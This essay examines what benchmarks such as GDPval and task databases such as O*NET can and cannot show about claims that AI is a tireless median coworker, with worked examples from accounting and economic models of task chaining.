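# What capability benchmarks miss when AI is described as a tireless median coworker

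## The claim that AI is a median coworker who never tires

The median-coworker claim is that an AI system can do a typical employee's work without getting tired. Some AI developers and forecasters use it to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with human-level ability across most mental work. Others use it as a forecast or to describe products already on sale. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has used it in all three ways.

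The claim is about labour, but most published measurements of AI ability cover only how well a system does on a fixed set of test problems, and the two are easy to confuse. Whether a good score supports the claim depends on what the claim asserts, which has varied between speakers and, in Altman's case, from year to year.

### Where the claim comes from

Altman's phrase goes back at least to August 2022, when Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, interviewed him at a summit that the firm ran. The conversation came out the next month as a podcast, Greylock's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2022). According to Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a summary of the recording, Altman said that for him AGI was the equivalent of a median human whom you could hire as a coworker. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of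 AGI* has a fuller wording: the system could do whatever you would be "happy with a remote coworker doing just behind a computer", and that included learning to be a doctor or a very competent coder. (The article places the remark on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022. This looks like a mix-up, since the words match the Greylock interview.)

In the same conversation, according to another summary of the Greylock recording, Altman reserved the word "superintelligence" for a higher level, a system that surpasses all humans combined, and treated the ability to learn new things as essential to AGI. The learning condition makes his definition of AGI harder to meet than it sounds, because the system must be able to become a doctor, which the median person is not. Miessler noticed this tension in *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means* and took Altman to mean a solid performer in skilled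 work, well above the population median.

The phrase "median human" reached a wider readership through New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), a profile in which Elizabeth Weil gave it as an example of Altman being tone-deaf. Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, also objected to the comparison, calling it "a bit offensive", International Business Times UK reported. These objections concern the dignity of the people being compared with AI and don't address whether the comparison is accurate.

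*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, proposes a scale of time for AGI rather than a single line that a system either has or has not crossed. A "t-AGI" is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. A one-second AGI would beat most experts at trivia and at recognising objects in pictures. A one-hour AGI would do so at problem sets, short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs, a one-month AGI at supervising large projects or founding a startup, and a one-year AGI at basically everything. Ngo chose experts because most people have almost no experience of most tasks, so "beating most humans" at coding or chess is not well defined. He chose time because he thought staying coherent over long periods was very difficult for both people and machines, and because a language model moves further from its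 training material the longer an episode runs. Ngo's definition does not mention a coworker, but it adds duration to Altman's. The time horizon, a later measure of the length of task an AI can finish, rests on a related idea.

In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the near future of AI, Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast that by 2027 AI companies would have something like a "drop-in remote worker". It would join a company, go through onboarding like a new hire, message colleagues, use the company's software, and work alone for the equivalent of weeks to finish a project. He thought the models of 2024 lacked three things. The first was the ability to use a computer as a person does. The second was the ability to think for long. He estimated that GPT-4 could make coherent use of only some hundreds of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), equivalent to a few minutes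 of human thought, while months of work would take millions. The third was knowledge of the company, a gap he called the "onboarding problem". He compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes ago and had not yet read the company's documents or spoken to the team.

Aschenbrenner also had an economic reason for the image. Before a firm gets much out of weaker AI systems, it has to do the tedious work of rebuilding its procedures around them. A system that can take the place of a remote employee needs far less of this work, so he expected the economic gains to arrive rather suddenly once such a system existed.

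In 2025 Altman's comparisons became more modest and more specific. In January he wrote in a blog post, *Reflections* (2025), that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. In February he asked readers of *Three Observations* (2025) to imagine a software agent that would eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision, would not have the biggest new ideas, and would be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others". He called it a relatively junior virtual coworker, then asked readers to imagine a million of them. By June he was describing existing AI, which he said on a panel was "like an intern that can work for a couple of hours" (Fore, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ready for entry-level jobs*). At the same event he said that people who assign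 work to agents, check its quality and give feedback sound like managers of junior staff (Shibu, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says AI Agents Are Like a Team*). Cloud Wars printed a longer quotation, in which he added that this was "not evenly distributed yet".

The idea that the coworker never tires comes partly from people who retell the claim. Fore wrote of agents that would soon run for days without pause, and Miessler of a worker whom you could train to do anything and who would then do it consistently. Altman himself has since set a higher bar. On a later podcast, which Windows Central covered in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he suggested that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and complained that nobody had ever defined it, although he had offered a definition in 2022. His candidate test for superintelligence still compares AI with people at work,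 but those people are now a president, the head of a major company and the director of a very large laboratory.

### What the framing gets right

The coworker comparison has value beyond salesmanship. Most adults have had coworkers and know roughly what it means to rely on one, whereas very few could say what a score on a graduate-level science test implies. Altman's 2022 wording even contains a usable test, which is whether an employer would be happy with the work. That standard is demanding, because an employer would not be happy with a report that has nine correct paragraphs and an invented customer in the tenth.

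The framing is also economically relevant, because firms pay people to get work done, and an AI system affects wages, hiring and output to the extent that it does some of that work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made much the same point when he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the field was "moving out of testing on benchmarks". The comparison also includes things that a quiz leaves out, such as learning on the job and the manager's time. Someone who hears "junior employee" expects to give instructions and check results, and will budget for both.

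The word "coworker" implies all these things at once, so a listener who accepts that an AI writes as good a memo as a colleague will tend to assume it has the colleague's other qualities too.

### Tasks, jobs and the AI that does them

A junior accountant at a mid-sized company, for example, closes the books each month, making sure the accounts are complete and correct so that managers can rely on them. She compares the bank statement with the company's own records and explains every difference. She records costs the company has incurred but not yet been billed for (accruals). She spreads the yearly insurance premium over twelve months and records wear on the machines as an expense. Finally, she compares the totals with last month's and explains anything that looks strange.

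Each of these is a task, meaning work with a result that somebody can check. Her job is everything her employer has given her to do, including the parts that aren't in the job description, such as getting an invoice out of a warehouse manager who does not answer email. Her occupation is the class of similar jobs across many employers, and catalogues such as the US government's O*NET list what workers do by occupation. The three are easy to confuse. An AI might be able to do most of the tasks found across accounting and still be unable to do any single accountant's job, because every job includes a few of the tasks it cannot do.

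A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Given an invoice, it can propose the account to charge. An agent is an AI model that acts in many steps with tools such as a browser, files or a command line. It can download the bank statement, post an entry, check whether the totals agree, and decide what to do next. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs its steps. For the month-end close, the scaffold might hold the login to the accounting system, a running list of finished steps, and a rule that large entries need a manager's approval. Aschenbrenner describes more elaborate scaffolds in which one model makes a plan, another proposes solutions and another criticises them. He also points out that the same model can do much better inside a good scaffold than without one, so a statement about what "the AI" can do is usually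 about a model and a scaffold together.

### Four claims in one

With the accountant in view, the median-coworker claim comes apart into four claims. An AI system could satisfy any of them without the others.

The most obvious claim is that the AI's work on an ordinary task from the job is about as good as a typical employee's. Given a bank statement and a ledger, for example, it would match the entries and flag any left unmatched, with about as many mistakes as an accountant's colleagues would make. Testing this claim requires specifying which colleagues and the conditions they worked under.

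The claim also implies evenness, meaning similar quality across all the tasks of the job. Suppose an AI reconciles the bank account better than the finance director could, but invents the accruals. Its average quality may match a median accountant's, but the month's profit is wrong, so its work is not equivalent to a median accountant's. People's skills tend to come together. Somebody who can explain why the cost of freight went up in March can almost certainly read a bank statement, so a manager who has seen an employee do a few things well can guess the rest. Calling an AI a "coworker" encourages the same guess, but Altman's phrase "surprisingly bad at others" is a reason not to make it.

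Endurance means that quality holds over time, and a lack of fatigue doesn't guarantee that. An AI doesn't tire, which is a real advantage over an accountant at nine in the evening on the last day of the monthly close. But a worker can get worse for other reasons. The close takes several days, and Thursday's work depends on Monday's. If by Thursday the agent has lost track of having already recorded the insurance cost, it will record it again. Aschenbrenner wrote that the models of 2024 went off the rails or got stuck after a while. Whether newer ones still do has to be measured, because we can't infer it from their lack of fatigue. Endurance also covers repetition, since an employer wants the books closed correctly all twelve times a year.

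The last ability is handover, which means taking on a job with its context and its unclear instructions. The accountant's manager says something like "close March, and be careful with the warehouse lease" rather than giving her a specification. She knows what was wrong with the lease in February, or whom to ask, and she can tell which questions are worth interrupting him for. This is the onboarding problem again. Aschenbrenner thought that a model able to read very long documents might overcome this by reading the company's files as a new hire would. That would help with whatever the company has written down.

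People disagree about how to count such knowledge. One commenter on Ngo's post, who had helped design an unusual laser sensor, said that after a month or two of puzzling over the device he could answer new questions about it almost at once. He argued that the skill lay in those months of learning, which a comparison by answering time misses. Ngo replied that the fair test is then the whole month's work, and that quizzing an AI on what one expert happens to have studied is cherry-picking. Ngo may well be right about research, but an employer wants exactly what this accountant has picked up, because it is about the employer's own books. Her ten-minute decision about an odd bill draws on all the closes she did before it, so an AI that gets the bill and the same ten minutes is not doing the same task.

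People can therefore mean different things by "coworker". The agent in Altman's *Three Observations* does better than median work, at least for a junior engineer. But Altman says explicitly that its work is uneven, limits its endurance to a couple of days, and leaves much of the handover to human supervisors. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker needs all four of quality, evenness, endurance and handover.

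### What a benchmark score can test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A bookkeeping benchmark might have five hundred exercises, on which some agent scores 90%. To build it, somebody had to choose tasks with answers that can be marked, collect the documents for each, and rewrite the instructions until only one answer was right. This preparation keeps the marking from being arbitrary, but it also means that the test's author has already done part of the job, such as finding the missing invoice and working out what the manager meant.

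Benchmarks also miss endurance, because each exercise normally starts afresh with correct inputs, so a mistake in exercise 12 doesn't affect exercise 13. In the real close, a wrong opening balance makes every figure that depends on it wrong. An average score also hides how evenly errors are spread. One agent might fail a tenth of the time on every kind of exercise, while another might always get accruals wrong, which make up a tenth of the set, and everything else right. Both score 90%. A manager could use the second agent tomorrow by doing the accruals herself, but she would have to check every entry the first one made.

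The remaining part of the claim is typical quality, which a benchmark score alone can't establish. A score of 90 per cent doesn't show how a model compares with accountants until some accountants have done the same exercises, with the same documents and a reasonable amount of time. The exercises must also match the kinds of task in the job and how often each comes up. A set made up mostly of textbook questions about accounting rules would mostly measure knowledge that a junior accountant looks up when she needs it.

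A designer can write longer tasks or leave the instructions vague, and such a test does measure endurance and handover to some degree. But a single score then combines several abilities, so when the agent fails, somebody has to read through its steps to find out whether the bookkeeping, the length of the work, or the instructions caused the failure.

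## Breaking a job into tasks

To judge whether a set of exercises represents a job, researchers need a list of the job's tasks and how often each comes up. For American occupations, the usual source is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database that the US Department of Labor runs for job seekers, career advisers, employers and public agencies. AI researchers adopted it because it covers almost every kind of work in one format. OpenAI used it when choosing the occupations for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, and most estimates of how many jobs AI could affect start from O*NET's lists.

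### What the database records

The database has 1,016 occupational titles and detailed data on 923 of them, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. The core of each entry is a list of task statements, each a sentence describing one duty. The programme's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 of these in the latest release, or about 20 per occupation.

Workers in the occupation say whether each task is part of their job, how important it is and how often they do it. A task counts as "core" if at least 67% of them call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale. The other tasks on the list are "supplemental". The programme drops a task if fewer than 25% find it relevant (the limit used to be 10%), so the list can leave out work that one in five workers does.

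To find these workers, a contractor draws a random sample of workplaces from a commercial register of roughly 18 million, favouring those likely to employ people in the occupations it needs. A contact at each workplace passes questionnaires to randomly chosen employees. For occupations that are small, new or hard to reach, the contractor asks experts such as supervisors and trainers instead. Experts have supplied the data for about a quarter of occupations. O*NET estimated, in a request to the government to continue the surveys after 2024, that this share could rise to 40% by February 2027 because fewer firms and employees now respond.

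O*NET renews its task ratings slowly. According to O*NET, some part of every entry changes each year, but the change can be to job titles or lists of software. In the six yearly updates before 2026, the programme renewed task ratings for between 78 and 100 occupations at a time. At that pace, a full round takes nine to twelve years. The August 2026 update covered 205 occupations, according to the programme's *What's New?* (2026). Even so, the last four updates together reached at most 453 of the 911 occupations that have task ratings. About half of the ratings, or more, therefore describe work as people did it before the middle of 2023.

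O*NET's public site lists 13 tasks for customer service representatives, an occupation with about 2.8 million employees in the US. Most are predictable, such as talking to customers, recording each contact, working out charges, refunding money and passing unresolved complaints to another department. Others apply only to some employers. For example, the list includes checking whether an insurance policy covers a loss, which workers at a shoe retailer's call centre don't do.

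The entry for paralegals shows how the ratings work. A summary by the Voorhees Center, *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, which uses data from May 2022, includes these four tasks, with importance on a scale that runs to 100:

| Task | How often | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing legal documents such as briefs, wills and contracts | Daily | 84 |
| Preparing for trial, for example by organising exhibits | More than yearly | 79 |
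| Investigating the facts and law of a case | More than monthly | 78 |
| Meeting clients and other professionals about a case | More than weekly | 77 |

Preparing for a trial comes up a few times a year but may fill whole weeks when it does, and neither rating captures that. The importance scores are also close together. They are just as close for O*NET's *Correspondence Clerks* occupation, where keeping files scores 78, reading incoming letters 75 and gathering the relevant records 74. Weighting tasks by importance, as some studies do, makes little difference when the scores are this close.

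### From tasks to exposure scores

Economists were breaking jobs into tasks long before language models existed. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers had raised the demand for some workers and lowered it for others because a computer carries out rules that a programmer can write down. It therefore replaces people in routine tasks, such as calculating a payroll, and helps people who solve unfamiliar problems or persuade others, because it makes the information they need easier to get. The effect on an occupation depends on its mix of routine and nonroutine tasks.

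Language models blur that line because they can write a tactful letter to a customer, even though nobody could spell out the rules for writing one. Researchers nonetheless still list a job's tasks, judge what AI can do with each, and add up the results. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a forecasting model from the company that makes the Claude AI models, treats every job as a bundle of tasks in which AI may leave some tasks unchanged, assist with others, automate others, and add new ones.

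*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, applied the method to language models. The paper is now out of date as a measure of AI, but its exposure scores are still the standard ones. It labeled a task directly exposed if a language model alone could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half with no loss of quality, indirectly exposed if the model could do so only with additional software built around it, and not exposed otherwise. People with experience of rating model outputs for OpenAI assigned the labels, and GPT-4 labeled the tasks separately. The study estimated that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected.

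The rubric counted a task as "exposed" if AI could at least halve the time it took, but a task that takes half as long still needs somebody to do it. News reports often took the word to mean that AI could do the work. If every task in an occupation only just met the standard, the same staff could do twice the work, and all of them would still be needed. The labels also depend on what raters in 2023 thought a language model could do, yet Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) still uses the scores to rank more than 730 occupations when it compares employment trends.

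Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that a general benchmark shouldn't follow the occupational lists, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the few sectors where the most capable models bring the largest returns. Their benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance. That is a reasonable way to track the best models, but it can't test the median-coworker claim because many typical employees work in the omitted industries.

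### What people use Claude for

The Anthropic Economic Index is based on what people do with AI rather than what raters think it could do. Software classifies a sample of conversations with Claude, matches each to an O*NET task, and links it to the occupation that normally does that task, though the user may have a different job. In the latest edition, from June, Anthropic (2026) found that managers made up 23% of survey respondents, while management accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers were probably asking Claude for help with other kinds of work.

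Anthropic compares three figures for each occupation. Observed exposure is the share of its tasks that people already do with Claude, and theoretical exposure is the share that a language model could in principle do. Reported exposure comes from the survey, in which about 9,700 users estimated how much of their own work AI could do today entirely by itself. Reported exposure was higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American employees, so the sample doesn't represent the workforce. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year. Respondents most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the situation as things AI would never be able to handle.

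None of these figures measures whether the work was correct. Anthropic had tried to measure that in the January 2026 edition, using a million chat conversations and a million records from business software, all from November 2025. It found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. It then recalculated how much of each occupation Claude could do, weighting tasks by importance and success rate. Claude still did well across large parts of some jobs, including data entry and database design. But counting the failures cut the company's forecast of productivity gains roughly in half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

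In the January data, Claude saved proportionally more time on tasks that need more schooling. It also failed more often on harder tasks, but Anthropic found that the time savings grew faster with difficulty than the success rate fell. AI may therefore help most with difficult work.

Success in real use also depends on the user. People choose which tasks to hand over and can break long ones into pieces first. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and were still more likely to get a successful answer. The scaffold also matters. In the June figures, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat products but only one human prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People also delegated different amounts in the two settings, and part of that difference remained when Anthropic compared sessions that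 used the same model.

Users and Claude both seem to do more when the work is better paid. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had about one and a half times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude also wrote more in each turn.

### What a task list leaves out

The accountant from the previous section could tick off every task in her occupation's entry and still not see how her week is divided among them. O*NET's *Task Ratings* records the importance, relevance and frequency of each task, with sample sizes and margins of error, but not how long the task takes. Frequency is a poor substitute for duration, as trial preparation shows.

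The database doesn't record the order of tasks either. The accountant can't explain a change in freight costs until she has recorded the freight bills, but the two tasks are stored as separate rows. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, needed the order of tasks to study automation. For some business processes, they used a catalogue in which practitioners had listed the steps in sequence. For the occupations in O*NET, they asked a language model to order the tasks, then compared its sequences with the practitioners' and with computer logs of real work. The match was good, though not perfect.

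General task descriptions don't separate exceptions from routine work. The first task in O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, with an importance of 94, is operating computers to handle the accounts. This covers both posting a thousand ordinary invoices and working out what to do about one that arrived twice with different amounts. An AI that handles only the ordinary invoices might get credit for the whole task, though the exception may take the clerk longer than all the others combined.

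Task lists include coordination with colleagues, but mostly as general activities like "communicating with supervisors", which reveal little about who is waiting for whom. An accountant may spend an hour getting a warehouse manager to reply and ten seconds entering the number he gives her. Responsibility for the result isn't a task. When the bank asks about an error in the accounts, somebody has to explain it, so a firm that gives its bookkeeping to an AI still needs a person who knows the books well enough to do that.

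### Why hours matter more than the number of tasks

The missing hours distort estimates more than any of the other gaps. Suppose an occupation has 20 listed tasks and AI can do 16 of them, or 80% by count. If the other four are slow, like chasing invoices and meeting with auditors, the 16 might take up only 20 hours of a 40-hour week. Even if AI does all 16 instantly, the other four still take 20 hours, so the employee's output can at most double.

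The general rule needs two numbers. Let *s* be the share of working hours that the covered tasks take, and *k* the speed-up on those tasks. Work that used to take one hour now takes 1 − *s* hours for the uncovered part and *s*/*k* hours for the rest. Output per hour of the employee's time therefore grows by a factor of

1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up. The table compares the true share of hours in the example with the share estimated from the task count.

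| Speed-up on covered tasks (*k*) | Output if they take 50% of hours | Output if they take 80% of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.67 times |
| 5 times | 1.67 times | 2.78 times |
| 10 times | 1.82 times | 3.57 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 5 times |

Output can at most double, though a count of tasks would suggest it could rise fivefold. Beyond a speed-up of about ten, a faster AI hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining time goes on the other four tasks. This also limits the value of a worker who never tires. Working through the night can raise *k*, but it doesn't reduce the hours spent on tasks that AI doesn't cover.

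The speed-up, *k*, has to account for the time the employee spends giving instructions, checking and repairing. If the AI is instantaneous but checking takes a fifth of the time the task used to take, *k* is 5. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), an internal study, found that output per person rose but human attention became the bottleneck. By August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

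The limit of two holds only if the mix of tasks stays the same and the tasks the AI doesn't cover take as long as before. The formula also assumes that the AI's work is as good as the employee's. When it isn't, the damage can spread to tasks that somebody else did well.

### When one weak task spoils the rest

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Michael Kremer, 1993) presents an economic model in which a product requires several tasks, each done with some quality between 0 and 1. The product's value depends on all the qualities multiplied together, so a zero on any task makes the whole product worthless. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although the rest of the shuttle worked.

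In a model that multiplies the quality of each task, an accountant who does all four tasks of a month-end close at quality 0.8 produces 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41 of the full value. An AI that does three tasks perfectly and the accruals at 0.2 has the same average quality but produces only 0.2. If the AI does its three good tasks and the accountant does the accruals, they produce 0.8, about twice the accountant's result alone. In this model, an uneven AI can therefore be a very good partner for a median employee even if it would be a poor substitute.

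The accountant's remaining task has also become more important. Improving her accruals from 0.8 to 0.9 now adds 0.1 to the value of the close, up from about 0.05 before. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2026) develop this point in work on automation, in which a worker who hands some tasks to a machine spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better. Automation can then raise her pay, at least until the machine takes over those tasks too. They also find that firms automate in jumps, because automating one task changes the value of automating the others.

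In Kremer's model, a careless worker does the most harm where everyone else is excellent, so the best workers end up in the same firms. A median coworker would then be useful in an average firm but a liability in a very good one. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends the model to workers with two tasks each and finds that, after this sorting, skills can be correlated differently within a firm than in the whole population. An AI trial in one department may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on a whole industry.

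How much of this applies depends on the job. The month-end close resembles Kremer's case, but customer service doesn't, because a representative who is very bad at selling extra products can still arrange a refund well. Simple multiplication also leaves out checking, which lets a firm catch bad work before it spoils anything else.

### Redesigning the job

The calculations so far assume that the accountant's job stays the same, but firms can also change the job. Her employer could require the warehouse to send every invoice through an online form, so that nobody has to chase it. If that raises the share of hours AI can cover from 50% to 70%, the limit on output rises from 2 to 3.3 times the original level, even if the AI doesn't improve.

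Demirer and colleagues analyse a subtler kind of redesign, in which a firm decides where people check the AI's work. They describe a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If the AI only drafts the report, she has to check the draft. If it also fetches the data and does the analysis, she still checks only the draft, with about the same effort, though an error is more likely. The firm can therefore gain by giving the AI a step that she would do better herself, because if she did it, she would first have to check the AI's work on the step before. In this model, AI is most valuable when the steps it does well are next to each other.

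Actual use fits this account. The study found that the steps AI does occur in unbroken runs far more often than chance would produce. AI was more likely to do similar steps in workflows where it already did the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those with scattered exposed steps used AI less. This is evidence against relying on exposure scores alone, since two occupations with the same score can offer very different savings. The model also implies that improvements in AI may have little effect for some time, then a large and sudden one once AI is reliable enough to do longer runs of steps. Aschenbrenner also expected a sudden gain, but he thought it would come from AI that firms could use without reorganising.

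Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use AI heavily. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved rebuilding roles and workplaces around Claude. All 58 companies were Anthropic customers, so the sample probably omits firms that tried Claude and gave up. An experiment with startups by Kim and colleagues (2026), cited by Demirer and colleagues, gives better evidence on cause and effect. The startups had the same AI tools and training, and differed only in what their founders learned about reorganising work around the tools. The results supported the view that new technology brings benefits mainly when the organisation changes with it.

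Redesign makes the coworker comparison harder to apply. If a firm has to change its forms, checks and job descriptions before AI is much use, AI isn't anything like a drop-in colleague, even if it saves the firm more than a colleague would have. It is also unclear what the remaining human jobs will look like. In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI takes over skilled steps, which makes it cheaper to employ one person for a wide range of work. But AI can also make it easier to hand work from one person to another, which favours narrow jobs. The accountant might end up with a broad job overseeing the close for three subsidiaries, or a narrow one handling disputed invoices all month.

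## Choosing which humans to compare with

A task list shows what the accountant does each month, but not how well a typical person does it. To judge whether an AI's accruals are median work, someone first has to choose whose accruals to compare them with, and that choice can completely change the result.

### Median of whom?

Taken literally, Altman's "median human" is the median adult, who doesn't know what an accrual is. Current AI models would easily beat that person at most of an accountant's desk work, but so would a second-year accounting student. No firm would hire the median adult as an accountant, so the comparison has little bearing on employment.

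"Median coworker" is much better read as the median worker in the occupation. This reading is also the hardest to test, because researchers would need a random sample of, say, accountants, including mediocre ones, who were willing to spend days on exercises. People with strong CVs are easier to recruit, but using them makes the "human baseline" an expert baseline.

The gap between experts and other capable people can be very wide. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, experts with PhDs score 65%, while skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access, according to *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. An AI that scored 50% would do much better than the non-experts but clearly worse than the experts. The choice of comparison group matters wherever an AI's score falls between the two groups' scores. It no longer matters on this test,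 because GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, scored 96.0%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

A newcomer may have the skill for a job but lack the context. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) mentions that engineers at the evaluation group METR were about ten times faster at maintaining their own code than outsiders given the same tasks. Some of that difference may be talent, but much of it presumably comes from knowing the code. An AI that starts work with a folder of invoices and no history is in the outsiders' position, so comparing it with the accountant who already has the job measures skill and context together.

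The right comparison depends on the decision. A firm considering replacing its accountant should compare the AI with her, including what she knows about the warehouse lease. If the firm only needs cover while she is on leave, it should compare the AI with an agency temp, and the AI could easily be better than the temp but worse than her. An economist predicting wages across the profession should compare the AI with the median accountant.

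### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues use experts from 44 occupations. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose the occupations with the largest total pay, usually five, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's O*NET tasks were digital. People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) includes lawyers, nurses, accountants and software developers, but also concierges, private detectives and police supervisors.

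OpenAI then recruited people from these occupations to write tasks based on their own work. Recruits needed at least four years' experience, and averaged 14. They also needed a record of promotion or recognition, and had to pass an interview and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product the professional made in response. Other professionals reviewed each task an average of five times, and the writers revised it between reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and based its headline results on these.

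In one published GDPval task, an audio technician has to make a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The request specifies which singers use earpieces, where the drummer's loudspeaker goes, which instruments the bass player brings, and which direction to number the loudspeakers. GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and some take weeks.

Another professional in the same occupation graded the work by looking at the request, the files and two or more unlabeled products, then ranking the products. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because models have recognisable habits and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time.

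At the launch in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

More recent scores mostly don't compare models with people. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported a different measure, GDPval-AA, and the launch tables for GPT-6 Astra in September included neither GDPval nor GDPval-AA. GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis' own version of the test. It uses the same 220 tasks, but a panel of three AI models judges the work, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The results are Elo ratings, as in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one side wins. The current version measures models against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating is fixed at 1600, according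 to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with 1866, a 266-point lead over DeepSeek that means the judges should prefer its work about 82% of the time. That is useful for choosing a model, but it doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

OpenAI's announcement described the 2025 models as roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. That counts only the computing. In the paper's fuller calculation, GPT-5 needs about four and a half minutes for a task, and an expert then spends 109 minutes checking the result. In the 61% of cases where it falls short, the expert does the task from scratch, in 404 minutes. The expected total is

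4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

or 11% less than the expert would need alone. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that lost far more often, using AI first would have taken longer than not using it.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark covers only work on a computer and has no tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people. They also note that the model gets one attempt and no feedback. OpenAI also concedes in its announcement that a written list of tasks leaves out part of most jobs.

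### Why a 50% rate is not parity

A win-or-tie rate of 50% sounds like a draw, but it is slightly worse than one. Suppose two equally good workers tie in a share *t* of comparisons and split the rest evenly. Each then has a win-or-tie rate of

*t* + (1 − *t*)/2 = (1 + *t*)/2

If a tenth of comparisons are ties and ties are counted with wins, equal workers each score 55%. An AI that scores 50% with the same share of ties wins 40% of the time and loses 50%. The public GDPval leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, uses wins alone by default.

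The choice of experts has the opposite effect. An AI that matches a lawyer with 14 years' experience may well beat the median lawyer most of the time. At 85%, it would be surprising if it didn't, at least on tasks like these. But this is an inference, because nobody gave the tasks to a sample of ordinary lawyers.

A bigger difficulty is generalizing from single products to a worker, since each comparison covers one deliverable and an employer gets a year's worth. An average rate of 50% can also hide uneven work, and the launch results were uneven. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text but 48% on slides. Its strength was appearance, such as layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. Win rates for all models also fell as the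 tasks got longer.

The rate also counts every loss equally. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to look at the tasks GPT-5 had lost and judge how bad its work was. The most common verdict, for nearly half, was that the work was usable but not as good as the professional's. In 23% of cases, the new grader thought GPT-5's work was better. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, which covers work such as a wrong diagnosis, advice to commit fraud or an insult to a customer. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so the catastrophic cases were a little under 2% of everything it produced. The professionals presumably produced some very bad work too, but the experts regraded only GPT-5's losses, so we can't compare the two on their worst work.

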